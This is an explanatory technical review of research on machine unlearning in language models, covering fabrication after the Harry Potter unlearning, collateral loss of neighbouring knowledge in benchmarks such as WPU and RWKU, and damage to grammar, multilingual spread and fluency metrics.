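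Whether these answers count as over-scrubbing depends on the unlearning request. A model retrained without the novels would still have been trained on newspapers, encyclopedias and film reviews, so it would almost certainly know that Harry Potter is a character created by Rowling. By that standard, the answer that he is a British actor clearly shows that unlearning removed too much. Drawing on copyright, Qu and colleagues similarly argue that a Wikipedia-style summary should stay available, and that a model that can't give one should say the information is not accessible.

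### Is the base model to blame?

Eldan and Russinovich anticipated part of this criticism in a blog post. They wrote that the tendency to fabricate was "an inherent trait" of Llama-2-7b, which often makes up responses about unfamiliar entities, and not a byproduct of unlearning.

Llama-2 already made mistakes about fiction before it was trained to forget Harry Potter. When Qu and colleagues asked it for magical sports and games from fantasy worlds, it correctly placed Quidditch in Rowling's novels but credited wizard's chess, which comes from the same novels, to Patrick Rothfuss. In Eldan and Russinovich's examples, the original model described a textbook as one of the hardest classes at Hogwarts.

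But the original model correctly identified Harry Potter and the series Hogwarts comes from, and it correctly answered both of Qu and colleagues' questions about the author. The false replies to these questions therefore appeared only after unlearning. Unlearning made the subject unfamiliar, and the model then invented answers about it, as it already did about other unfamiliar subjects. Developers can expect the same result when they remove knowledge of a person from a model that invents answers about people it has no information on.

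The reply doesn't show whether unlearning also strengthened the habit, but the method gives some reason to suspect it did. Its labels always supply a plausible next word and are never designed to express ignorance. Each label is also a single token, so even if the original model gives its most likely continuation of "Jon is a British" a probability of only 30 percent, training treats that continuation as the only right answer. A later revision of the method, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, trains on the full set of probabilities instead.

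*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial control by comparing the released model's answers with Llama-2-7B's answers to the same prompts. For each group of similar prompts, a language model compared a sample of the answers and proposed a description of how the two models differed. Another language model then scored new answers against that description without being told which model had written them. A description passed if these scores separated the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of tests.

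No description passed in 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, and an average of fewer than one passed in 15 groups about common misconceptions. But about 10 of 50 passed for BOLD, a collection of sentence openings, many about particular people and things. Pope and colleagues summarise those that passed as describing more blanks and placeholders, more incorrect statements and more people in the wrong roles. BOLD isn't about Harry Potter, so on this evidence unlearning caused some false answers that the base model would not have given.

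The effect was mild. Given one answer from each model, the best description could be used to tell which was which about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Each description also combines several differences, so a pass doesn't prove that incorrect statements in particular became more common. Pope and colleagues name the base model only as Llama2-7B, which could mean the plain version rather than the chat version that Eldan and Russinovich started from. But comparing a plain model with a chat model would probably have produced large differences on the personality prompts, and there were none.

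Eldan and Russinovich could test their reply directly by asking the original model about invented book series with similar names and counting how often it makes up an author or a plot, but they published no such count. If the original model did this as often as the unlearned model does for Harry Potter, they would be right about the rate of fabrication.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their method might unlearn "a super-set of the unlearn target". Their example of an unwanted loss is the Wikipedia article on Harry Potter, and they suggest fine-tuning on such material to restore it. Besides 2.1 million tokens of the novels, their forget set contained about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and "wiki-like entries about the books". They therefore trained the model directly against encyclopedia-style knowledge of the series, which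 made this loss likely.

Subjects outside the forget set are a better test of collateral damage. Lynch and colleagues tested five: English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the production of the Harry Potter films. They used ChatGPT to write 45 to 50 prompts on each and adapted the familiarity score to the new subjects. The unlearned model scored lower than the original on four of the five and the same on the other. They single out mythology and film production as significant losses. A request to forget the novels doesn't cover English mythology, so the loss there is the strongest evidence from the released model that forgetting spread beyond its target.

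The evidence is limited because the test used only fifty prompts, and one language model wrote them while another graded the answers. The familiarity score also rewards characteristic names and terms, which the method trains the model to avoid, so a lower score may mean that the model still knows the subject but has stopped using its vocabulary.

Lynch and colleagues raise this objection about Harry Potter. They used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions about the series and asked the model for short answers or for a choice between two options. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short answers and only slightly worse on the two-option questions. A model that describes Harry Potter as an actor can still answer many questions about him. Shostack saw the same thing in one conversation, when he described a man whose life was ridiculous because his name was Harry Potter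 and the model explained that the man shared his name with the hero of J.K. Rowling's series. The model may therefore make false attributions because it has trouble retrieving knowledge it still has. If the same is true of mythology or *The Lord of the Rings*, the familiarity score overstates what the model has lost. Lynch and colleagues did not run trivia tests on the neighbouring subjects.

Later work measured such losses by accuracy, on a much larger scale and with other methods. For *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions at increasing distances from 584 topics in biology. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every method reduced accuracy most near its target and less further away. The pattern was nearly identical in three other base models, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest that it depends more on the method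 than on the model. *PreUnlearn* (2026) also reports that the damage declines with distance, though some remains even in distant subjects. These results make the losses reported by Lynch and colleagues more plausible but do not confirm them for this model.

### What chosen transcripts cannot show

A transcript proves that a model can give a certain answer, but it is weak evidence of how often the model does so. By a simple count, six of the model's ten main replies to Shostack contain a false claim about a term or work from fiction. Shostack chose his prompts to provoke traces of the books. Even if he had drawn them at random from everything users ask about the novels, six out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 percent. He also misremembered two of the phrases he was testing, which should have been "the boy who lived" for Harry and "must not be named"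 for Voldemort. The slightly wrong wording may have encouraged wrong answers.

The model's answers also vary by chance, because the program normally draws each token at random. When Shostack asked about a boy who had survived an attack by an evil wizard, the model returned nothing. When he repeated the question, it produced a story about a ten-year-old called Jack on a camping trip. Alkhatib and colleagues removed this variation by always taking the most probable token, so anyone can reproduce their "Quaffle" answer, though it is only one answer to one prompt.

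Most of the transcripts also lack a control. Shostack did not put his questions to the original model, and Alkhatib and colleagues print no answers from it. Qu and colleagues do, but their paper links to the plain version of Llama-2 rather than the chat version. None of them could compare the answers with those of a model retrained without the novels, which would show how much a model learns about Harry Potter from other sources. Counting how often the model confuses fact with fiction would require a fixed list of prompts, several answers to each from both the original and the unlearned model, and graders who check whether each answer is true without knowing which model gave it. The 300 familiarity prompts could have served as the list, but Eldan and Russinovich graded the answers only for traces of the books.

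No similar test appears to have been published of a commercial model that its developer retrained to forget something and then released. The nearest experiments instructed GPT-4 to behave as if it had forgotten. Thaker and colleagues told it to answer as though it had never known the novels, and it showed less familiarity with them than the fine-tuned Llama-2 did. Shostack asked it to act as a model trained to forget Harry Potter. It declined to discuss "he who shall not be named", but mentioned the Harry Potter series when it declined. Neither experiment changed the model's weights, so they cannot show what retraining would have damaged. Testing a commercial model properly would also require access to the version from before the unlearning. Meta had published the weights of Llama-2, but a company that sells access to its models over the internet has no obligation to keep the old version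 available.

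## Experiments on real people: what is lost besides the target

Researchers need many questions about topics closely related to the target, with correct answers to check against, to measure what else a model loses. Real people are convenient targets because their Wikipedia pages supply both the facts to forget and links to facts the model should keep. The measured loss depends on whether the developer wants the model to forget a person or only the connection between that person and one fact.

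### One link or the whole person

Sinha, Mandal and Kankanhalli (2024), in *UnStar*, explain this difference with a fictional character. The model should forget that Harry Potter studied at Hogwarts but still know that he is a wizard and that Hogwarts is a school of magic.

UnStar is a form of counterfactual tuning. The model writes many paraphrases of the question "Where did Harry Potter study?", each with a wrong answer. If it still answers a paraphrase correctly, it also writes a justification for the wrong answer, for example that Harry attended Ilvermorny because it was the leading wizarding school in North America. The program then fine-tunes the model on the question, the wrong answer and the justification. It also trains the model on correct answers to questions in the retain set. Afterwards, the model placed Harry at schools such as the "Enchanted Academy", but it still described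 him as a fictional hero and named Ron and Hermione as his best friends.

Sinha and colleagues print these answers beside worse ones from "targeted unlearning", which include the claim that Harry Potter is a British actor. Several of the worse answers match those that Eldan and Russinovich published from their model, but that model was meant to forget the whole series, so the comparison is between two different requests. The link between Harry and Hogwarts also remained in places. When a test sentence described someone whose forehead scar starts to burn as he walks towards the great hall, the UnStar model completed it with "Hogwarts". The invented name of Harry's school also changes, from "Mystic School" in one reply to "Arcaneum" in another.

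This demonstration covers one fact about one fictional character. In the two main test sets for real people, both from 2024, the model has to forget the whole person. These test sets can measure damage to the model's knowledge of linked people, places and works, but they can't show whether removing someone's address also removes her profession.

### Other facts on the same page

Liu and colleagues built one of these test sets. It applies their rule that a model which forgets the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach must keep the other facts on his page, such as those about the town of Rantzau. They set five criteria for success:

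| Criterion | What the model should do | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning efficacy | Give no correct information about the person | Word overlap with the correct answer, and a GPT-4 rating of leaked facts |
| Model utility | Answer all other questions correctly, including those about other facts on the page | Word overlap with the correct answer, and a GPT-4 rating of quality |
| Response quality | Reply sensibly when asked about the person | A GPT-4 rating of quality, and a count of repeated phrases |
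| Hallucination avoidance | Admit ignorance instead of inventing facts about the person | The share of replies that GPT-4 classes as saying the information is unavailable |
| Adversarial robustness | Withhold the facts even from users who try to trick it | The lower efficacy score under two attacks |

The test set, Wikipedia Person Unlearning (WPU), covers 100 people, and each person's Wikipedia page serves as the forget set. GPT-4 wrote three groups of questions. The 476 forget questions ask about the 100 people, for example which post Wattenbach held in Berlin. The 1,826 "hard-retain" questions ask about things that a person's page links to, and GPT-4 was told to make them answerable without knowledge of the person. The 493 "general-retain" questions ask about unrelated celebrities such as Elon Musk. Liu and colleagues kept a forget question only if Llama-2-7b-chat answered it correctly,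 and a person only if at least four questions passed. They describe no such filter for the retain questions, so the original model may have answered some of them incorrectly.

### Averaging over twenty strangers

Liu and colleagues also proposed a method that extends the name-swapping in the Harry Potter experiment. It repeats the swap with 20 obscure names, changes those names in the predictions back to Wattenbach's, averages the 20 sets of probabilities and trains the model on the average. It uses no retain set.

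To see why the average matters, suppose the model gives a 50 percent probability to Berlin as Siegfried Drescher's birthplace, to Rome as Giovanni Carbone's and to Stockholm as Elsa Nordström's, and almost none to the other two cities in each case. A model trained only on the predictions for Drescher would learn to favour Berlin as Wattenbach's birthplace, which is false. In the average, each city has only about 17 percent, so no answer stands out. Liu and colleagues found that replies such as "I don't know" became more common as they averaged over more names, although they trained the model only on Wikipedia pages and never on refusals.

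Changing the names back prevents a different error. In a test without this step, Donald Trump's name replaced that of the actress Dany Robin, and the trained model gave his birth name when asked for hers.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with seven others on Llama-2-7b-chat. They printed sample answers from models meant to forget Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist, historian and poet. The table below includes one question about Varchi, one about a linked town that grew through farm trade, wool and silk, and one about an unrelated celebrity.

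| Method | Varchi's professions | Industries of Montevarchi | Donald Trump's reality show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The letter V, repeated | The non-word "Vargese", repeated | *The Apprentice* |
| NPO | An answer about Pope Benedict XVI | An answer about Montepulciano, another town | *The Apprentice* |
| Instruction in the prompt | No information | No information | No information |
| One replacement name | A Swiss-Italian physician | Wine | Probably *The Apprentice* |
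| Twenty replacement names | No information | Textiles, particularly wool and silk | Probably *The Apprentice* |

Gradient ascent often produced gibberish of this kind, even though its objective included a retain term on the Wikipedia pages of 100 other people. In this example it ruined the answer about the linked town but not the one about Trump, so a test with only celebrity questions would have missed the damage. Liu and colleagues don't print the original model's answers, so the NPO model's confusion of Montevarchi with Montepulciano may predate the unlearning.

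### What counts as admitting ignorance

Liu and colleagues write that their method answered over 90 percent of the questions about forgotten people by indicating that the information was unavailable, but a table in their appendix gives 84 percent. The higher figure may come from their charts, which divide each method's score by the best one. The best score in that table is 88 percent, and 84 divided by 88 is about 95 percent.

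The measure also gives models credit for some false replies. GPT-4 sorted every reply into one of two classes, a specific answer or unavailable information, and its instructions put the reply that someone is "actually a fictional character" in the second class. A model that calls a real historian fictional is therefore counted as avoiding hallucination, although it has confused fact with fiction. Liu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

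Gibberish also fits neither class. In the same table, gradient ascent has a rejection rate of 69 percent and a quality score of 0.01 out of 1. When Sinha and colleagues ran the WPU test on another model, Mistral 7B, gradient ascent scored best of all methods on hallucination avoidance and zero on response quality. The method with twenty names had a quality score of 0.86, so most of its replies were probably coherent.

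Admitting ignorance can also conflict with matching a reference model retrained without the data. In tests on TOFU's invented authors, Liu and colleagues found that training with one replacement name brought the model closer to the retrained reference than averaging over many names did. The retrained model gave some possible answers clearly higher probabilities than others, while averaging gave the true answer and altered versions of it similar probabilities. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that says it does not know and one that behaves as if it had never seen the data.

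### Why the fame of the target matters

Liu and colleagues included only people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. They left out celebrities and former presidents because facts about them appear in many documents and involve many other people and things, so they thought removing those facts was impractical without damaging the model. This is reasonable for a privacy test, since someone who asks for deletion is more likely to resemble Wattenbach than a president. But it means their good scores for model utility are little evidence of how a model would perform after unlearning famous people, which they expected to do the most harm. Even with obscure people, they acknowledge some loss compared with the original model.

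*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) targets 200 of the most famous people in the world, selected by Wikipedia page views so that many different models contain knowledge about them. The test supplies only a name, with no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues had the original model write passages about each person and then trained against those passages.

They wrote 13,131 prompts about the targets and 11,379 about neighbouring knowledge, which they define as closely related to the target but not entirely contained within it. If the target is Stephen King, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. To find neighbours, they followed the links on each person's Wikipedia page and used popularity and GPT-4 to filter the results. Some prompts are questions and others are sentences with a blank to fill.

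The main experiment removed one person at a time from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over 100 people. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, out of 100. The last column gives the retain cost calculated from these scores, with the neighbours as the retain set.

| Method | Target | Neighbours | Retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.6 | 90.7 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 0.31 |
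| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 0.34 |
| Refusal tuning | 33.1 | 67.4 | 0.50 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 | 55.7 | 0.52 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 41.9 | 55.2 | 0.94 |

Every method lowered the neighbour score. Counterfactual tuning, which trained the model to prefer invented descriptions of the target to true ones, lowered the neighbour score almost as much as the target score. On a second model, Phi-3 Mini, it also lowered retain performance more than the other methods did.

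A lower score does not always mean that the model has lost knowledge. The instruction in the prompt left the weights unchanged, so the 35-point drop on the neighbours came from withheld answers. Refusal tuning cut the score on neighbour questions from 85.3 to 45.6, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about neighbours fell only from 95.6 to 86.9. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions while keeping most of the facts. A user gets no answer whether the model refuses or has lost the fact, but a developer could probably reverse the refusals more easily than restore lost facts.

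Most of this damage did not show up on general benchmarks. None of the five methods lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects, by more than 2.1 points. But counterfactual tuning cut the score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, from 53.5 to 25.8.

Jin and colleagues also repeated gradient ascent with the person's Wikipedia page instead of the passages the model had written. Both runs reduced the target score to about 41 or 42, but the neighbour score was 68.1 with the Wikipedia page and 79.0 with the model's own passages. Jin and colleagues suggest that the page contains much irrelevant knowledge. This fits Liu and colleagues' concern about the other facts on Wattenbach's page, though the two sets of texts may also differ in style and length.

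A method's retain cost varies between experiments. Xu and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the same benchmark and removed less than nine points of target knowledge. Their results imply a retain cost of 0.92, three times Jin and colleagues' 0.30. Weaker training does not necessarily lower the retain cost. When Jin and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, gradient ascent removed about half as much knowledge of both the target and its neighbours, so the ratio stayed at 0.30.

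Removing many people at once was harder. With gradient ascent, the model began to collapse at 30 targets. NPO and counterfactual tuning could not remove the targets without hurting other knowledge. Refusal tuning was more stable.

There is no retrained reference model for any of these famous people. A model trained without any text that mentions King would have been trained on less text about *The Shining* and might be less accurate about its cast, so some of the lost knowledge about neighbours may be a proper consequence of the request. This is a much weaker justification for losing knowledge about an actor in an unrelated film.

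### How far from the target the damage reaches

WPU and RWKU test neighbours that a Wikipedia editor linked to the target. *PreUnlearn*, published in June 2026, measures distance by meaning instead, and uses passages on many topics rather than people. It converted Wikipedia passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, grouped similar passages into ten topics, and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. Same-domain knowledge consists of other passages from the forget set's topic, and distant-domain knowledge consists of passages from the other nine topics.

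The main measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. After gradient ascent without a retain term on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity was on average 5.2 times its old value on the forget set, 3.8 times in the same domain and 2.4 times in distant domains. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the logit of the target token. It and NPO did much less damage, raising perplexity on the forget set by 5 to 65 percent, and the average damage still fell with distance from the forget set.

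Perplexity can rise without the model losing facts, so *PreUnlearn* also reports results from a multiple-choice quiz on the passages, but only for gradient ascent on the Llama model. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 in the same domain and 2.9 in distant domains. For each point lost on the forget set, the model therefore lost about 0.4 points in the same domain and 0.3 in distant ones. The loss was clearly larger on the forget set than elsewhere, but the 0.7-point difference between the same domain and distant domains could be chance.

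The damage also differed from one forget set to another under identical settings, which raises the possibility of predicting it before unlearning. The quantity to predict is

log(perplexity ratio outside the forget set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set),

where each ratio is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before. Since the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss, this compares the rise in loss outside the forget set with the rise inside it. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and a value of 1 means as much damage outside as inside. For gradient ascent on the Llama model, the average ratios give about 0.8 in the same domain and 0.5 in distant domains.

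Three standard statistical models predicted this quantity from 80 features of the texts, such as their length, the variety of their vocabulary and the distance between the forget set and the other passages. They had no access to the unlearned model. The most informative feature was the distance between the centres of the two sets, and damage was smaller when they were farther apart. In tests on a topic absent from the training data, the best statistical model for each combination of language model and unlearning method explained 58 to 89 percent of the variation.

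Those figures overstate how useful the approach would be in practice, because a developer would have to pick the predictor before knowing which one works. For gradient ascent on the second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the three predictors explained 26, 50 and 75 percent of the variation on the new topic. The reported rank correlations, which measure how well a predictor orders cases from least to most damaged, are also inconsistent. For UNDIAL on the Llama model, the paper gives at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another, apparently for the same test. The predictors were also trained on 90 completed forget sets per model and method, so a developer would need to run many unlearning experiments before the predictors could help avoid any. The results support using text distance as a warning sign, but not as a replacement for testing the model afterwards.

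### How often the model read the fact

Fame affects unlearning partly because facts about famous people appear more often in the training data. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether such repetition makes facts harder to remove. To know how often each fact appeared in training, they first trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group appearing ten times as often as the others. They then made the models unlearn an attribute, such as a person's employer, using questions and answers from either the frequent or the infrequent group.

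In the smallest model, gradient ascent cut accuracy on the target questions to well below 20 percent for both frequent and infrequent facts. But the questions did not show how much the two groups differed. When the model had to complete a sentence from the biography instead, it kept about 20 percentage points more of the frequent facts than of the infrequent ones.

Accuracy also fell for people in neither the forget set nor the retain set, by 25 percent on questions but only 10 percent on sentence completion. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that unlearning harmed the model's ability to answer questions more than its underlying knowledge. Refusal tuning had a similar effect on the neighbours in RWKU.

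For real facts, they used OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. They counted how often both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital or a book and its author, appeared near each other in that data. The median count for the frequent facts was at least 100 times that for the infrequent facts. At the same loss of general ability, the model had usually forgotten less of the frequent facts than of the infrequent ones. In some runs the model stopped giving a frequent fact as an answer, but its accuracy in judging the same fact true or false stayed above 99 percent.

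This gives some support to Liu and colleagues' decision to leave out celebrities. If frequent facts need more training to remove, the extra training also makes more changes to the weights that neighbouring facts use. A single biography mixes common and rare facts. Millions of pages may mention that King writes novels, while only a few mention his primary school. Training hard enough to remove the first fact could easily destroy the second, along with rare facts about his neighbours. Krishnan and colleagues did not test for this damage, because they compared targets of different frequency rather than neighbours.

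In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether popular unlearning methods can remove everything a model knows about an entity, such as a person. The methods struggled to erase the entity completely, and the results depended heavily on the size of the forget set and how much of the knowledge about the entity it covered. A developer who wants complete erasure therefore needs a broad forget set, but a broader set is also likely to contain more facts about other people and places.

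Ma and colleagues also found that entities learned through fine-tuning were more vulnerable to unlearning than those learned in pretraining. Tests such as TOFU, which use fine-tuned material, may therefore make erasing a real person from a model look easier than it is.

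## Experiments on damage to sentence-level language

The tests on real people use neighbours chosen by subject, such as the cast of a film based on the target's book. A question can also resemble the target in its wording. A model trained to forget when J. K. Rowling was born may stop answering "When was Nelson Mandela born?", although Mandela has no connection with Rowling. The model may have lost Mandela's date of birth, or it may have become worse at handling questions of that form. In the second case, it could fail on a question about a story that the user has just pasted in, even though answering it requires no stored facts.

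### The same question about a different person

The Mandela question comes from Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, who compared three kinds of neighbour. They chose ten famous people as targets, used GPT-4o to write 150 questions about them, and collected three sets of questions that the model should still answer:

- The **same-domain** set has 150 questions about other people in the targets' professions, such as which river Mark Twain worked on as a steamboat pilot.
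- The **linked-entity** set has 182 questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to a target's page and back, such as what Emma Watson's first lead role was.
- The **same-form** set has 212 questions that reuse the wording of the forget questions but ask about something unrelated, as the Mandela question does.

To compare wording, Chang and Lee had GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder, then counted the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another. The similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the longer question. They counted two questions as having the same form if they scored at least 0.75, and kept scores for the other two sets at 0.4 or below.

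They applied four methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without a retain term, and adjusted the training so that all four caused roughly the same amount of forgetting. Besides gradient ascent, NPO and refusal tuning, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. Their score averages word overlap with the correct answer, the answer's probability, factual agreement, and similarity to the original model's reply. The table shows the percentage of that score lost on each set, calculated from their results.

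| Method | Same domain | Linked entity | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43 | 42 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| Refusal tuning | 74 | 72 | 77 |
| DPO | 70 | 76 | 82 |

The same-form set lost the most under every method, about 4 to 9 points more than the next worst set. This difference is small compared with the overall damage, since every set lost at least two fifths of its score.

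Chang and Lee write that scores also fell most on the same-form set when they tested Llama-2-7b-chat on TOFU's invented authors, but the scores in their appendix do not support this. Gradient ascent lowered scores by 42 percent on the same-domain set and 35 percent on the same-form set. The drops were 71 and 64 percent for refusal tuning, 55 and 42 percent for DPO, and about 61 percent on both sets for NPO. Each set had only 34 questions, so these differences are uncertain too, but the evidence that form matters most comes only from the experiment on real people.

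### Shared wording or a shared kind of fact

Questions with the same wording usually ask for the same kind of fact, so their answers can share words. In Chang and Lee's example, Rowling's and Mandela's birth dates both begin with "July". Training that penalises "July" after "When was J. K. Rowling born?" could make the model less likely to answer "July" for Mandela, even if its ability to process the question is intact.

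Chang and Lee tested part of this by rewording each retained question in three ways. The questions that had shared the targets' form still lost more than the others, by 2 to 9 percentage points depending on the method. Rewording should have removed most of this gap if exact wording were the only cause. They accept that the effect "isn't solely due to shared syntax" and also reflects related meaning.

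The similarity score mixes grammar with spelling. By this measure, "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" are about 90 percent alike, although one asks for a date and the other for a place. "On what date was X born?" is less than 60 percent similar to the first question, although it means the same. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of score to study how forgotten content returns, and again finds that form mattered more than topic. It also discusses comparing parse trees, which are diagrams of grammatical structure, as an alternative.

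In another comparison, Chang and Lee grouped the same-form questions by subject. Under gradient ascent, scores fell by 51 percent on questions about people and by 79 to 84 percent on questions about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. If the damage depended on how close a question's subject was to the targets, scores on questions about people should have fallen the most. But the published table lists identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error, so the comparison needs to be repeated.

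They also found that, during gradient ascent, the size of the gradient grew faster on questions with the same form as those being unlearned than on questions with a different form. This fits the idea that the two kinds of question share weights unequally, but the measurement leaves out the directions of the gradients, which also affect whether an update harms another text.

### Same-form questions as protection

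Chang and Lee then added a retain term and trained on one of the three sets during unlearning. One version of the term was ordinary training on correct answers, and the other kept the model's probabilities close to their original values. The table averages the losses over both versions and all four unlearning methods, again in percent.

| Set used as protection | Loss on same domain | Loss on linked entity | Loss on same form |
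|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 | 66 |
| Same domain | 59 | 58 | 63 |
| Linked entity | 56 | 55 | 64 |
| Same form | 52 | 54 | 53 |

The same-form questions gave the best average protection on all three sets, including the two with different wording. The same-domain questions did not protect even their own set, so a developer removing an author may gain little by filling the retain set with other authors.

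The runs behind these averages differed widely. With gradient ascent and ordinary training on the retain set, protection with same-form questions left the same-form score at 0.54, compared with 0.24 for same-domain protection and 0.77 before unlearning. With NPO, same-form protection scored lower than same-domain protection, at 0.37 compared with 0.41. Chang and Lee don't say whether they tested the model on the same questions they had used for protection. If they did, direct practice would explain part of the 53 percent figure, but not the smaller losses on the other two sets.

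### Which words of a prompt still affect the answer

All of these scores depend on whether the model gives the right answer, so they can't show whether it failed to read the question or failed to recall the fact. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* examines the prompt itself. It removes one token at a time and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. For a prompt x and an answer y, the contribution of token i is

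C(i) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without i, y),

where LP is the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Suppose the average is −0.2 with the full prompt and −1.5 without the word "Scotland". The contribution of "Scotland" is then 1.3. A contribution near zero means that removing the word makes no difference, and a negative one means that the word made the answer less likely.

The experiments covered six unlearning methods, three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and three subjects: BBC news, the Harry Potter books and hazardous biology. They tested whether the set of key tokens for each question, those with the largest positive contributions, stayed largely the same after unlearning. On the news questions, the set stayed largely the same in about 70 percent of cases where the model still answered correctly and in 35 percent of cases where it had forgotten the answer. The gap was 21 percentage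 points for Harry Potter and 6 for the multiple-choice questions on biology.

A model that loses these key tokens doesn't always misunderstand the question. Before unlearning, one model correctly answered that health workers in Scotland had accepted a pay rise of 6.5 percent. Afterwards, it answered 7 percent. The words "rise" and "Scotland" were no longer among its key tokens, but it still gave a percentage, as the question required.

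Other published answers look more like misreadings, because they are the wrong kind of answer for the question. Asked what term Israel used for the area it occupied in south Lebanon, a model replied "17 March". Asked which condition the singer Lewis Capaldi had, it gave another date. It answered a question about a voting deadline with a depth and a width in kilometres. These are selected examples, and the paper does not count how often such answers occur. A model might also have registered what the question asked but fallen back on phrases that were common in its news training.

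More training produced collapse. Asked "When did Samuel Paty get killed?", about a French teacher murdered in 2020, a collapsed model produced nonsense. No token in the prompt contributed to the output, not even the common words "when", "did" and "get". The paper cites this case to support its claim that collapse comes from penalising common words.

This finding rests on an illustrated example, not on a count of collapsed answers. It also follows almost automatically from how the score works. If a model prints a row of dots whatever the prompt contains, removing any word leaves the probability of those dots unchanged, so every word's contribution is near zero. The score shows that the output no longer depends on the prompt, but it would be the same even if the model's early layers still processed the sentence normally and damage near the output forced the dots.

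Some evidence suggests that grammar is harder to disturb than facts. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight the earlier words in a text, and normally give some words much more weight than others. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made these weights more even. On TOFU answers, the prediction error rose much more for words that carry facts than for function words such as "is" and "the". Very strong smoothing still makes the output incoherent. The researchers measured these errors in the smoothed model, which they use as a teacher for unlearning, not in a model damaged by gradient ascent or NPO.

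A likely reason, given by Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, is that function words usually have few plausible alternatives, so the model predicts them with little uncertainty. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its theory, which treats the updates from structural words mostly as noise. A fact may therefore disappear well before the grammar around it, which would explain why moderately unlearned models often write good sentences with false content.

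### Spread between languages

Grammar could also affect how far unlearning spreads in a multilingual model. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into ten languages, fine-tuned Aya-Expanse-8B on all of them, and then made it forget two invented authors in one language at a time. They used three methods, including NPO.

Forgetting was mostly limited to the language used for unlearning. After one method reduced the probability of the target answers in English to almost zero, the answers still had 25 percent of their former probability in French, 50 percent in Russian and 88 percent in Hindi.

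They compared this spread with three kinds of distance between languages, taken from a database of linguistic features. Syntactic distance, which covers features such as word order, correlated most strongly with the share of probability that survived, at 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.30 for distance based on the languages' sound inventories and 0.12 to 0.17 for distance based on other features of pronunciation.

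A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation, and there are clear exceptions. Korean is syntactically farther from English than Russian is, according to the same database, but the Korean answers kept only 32 percent of their probability. The 90 language pairs also come from ten languages, so they are not independent observations. French and English have similar grammar, but they also share an alphabet and much vocabulary, and the correlations do not separate these influences.

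The retain set is a better measure of over-scrubbing than the forget set, because the developer may want the model to lose the target facts in French too. In the same English run, the probability of retained answers fell by 25 percent in English, 10 percent in French and 5 percent in Hindi. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues report that this damage followed the same general pattern as the forgetting, but their correlations with syntax are for the forget set. Those correlations show that the model tends to forget facts together in languages with similar grammar, not whether it still handles that grammar correctly.

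### What fluency scores detect and miss

Unlearning studies usually check the quality of a model's language with automatic scores, which work well for gross failures such as repetition. *Large Language Model Unlearning*, an early study from 2023, shows a continuation that consisted only of the word "Harry", repeated. After unlearning in French, the Aya model answered a French question by repeating a name in a loop.

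Repetition scores detect such loops by counting how often the same two- or three-word sequences recur. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) applies one to replies to ordinary instructions, which can show whether the looping has spread beyond the target. A reply of many different words in random order would pass because it repeats nothing. The paper warns that repetitiveness does not show whether a reply is useful, so it also has a language model compare replies from the original and unlearned models without being told which is which.

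Perplexity can refer to two different tests. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measures it on fixed texts, using the same before-and-after ratio as *PreUnlearn*, and treats a ratio near 1 on retained text as a sign that fluency has survived. *Decouple to Forget* (2026) measures it on the model's own answers, so a model stuck repeating one word can score extremely well. If the model gives each repeated "Harry" a probability of 99 percent, the perplexity is about 1.01, close to the minimum of 1.

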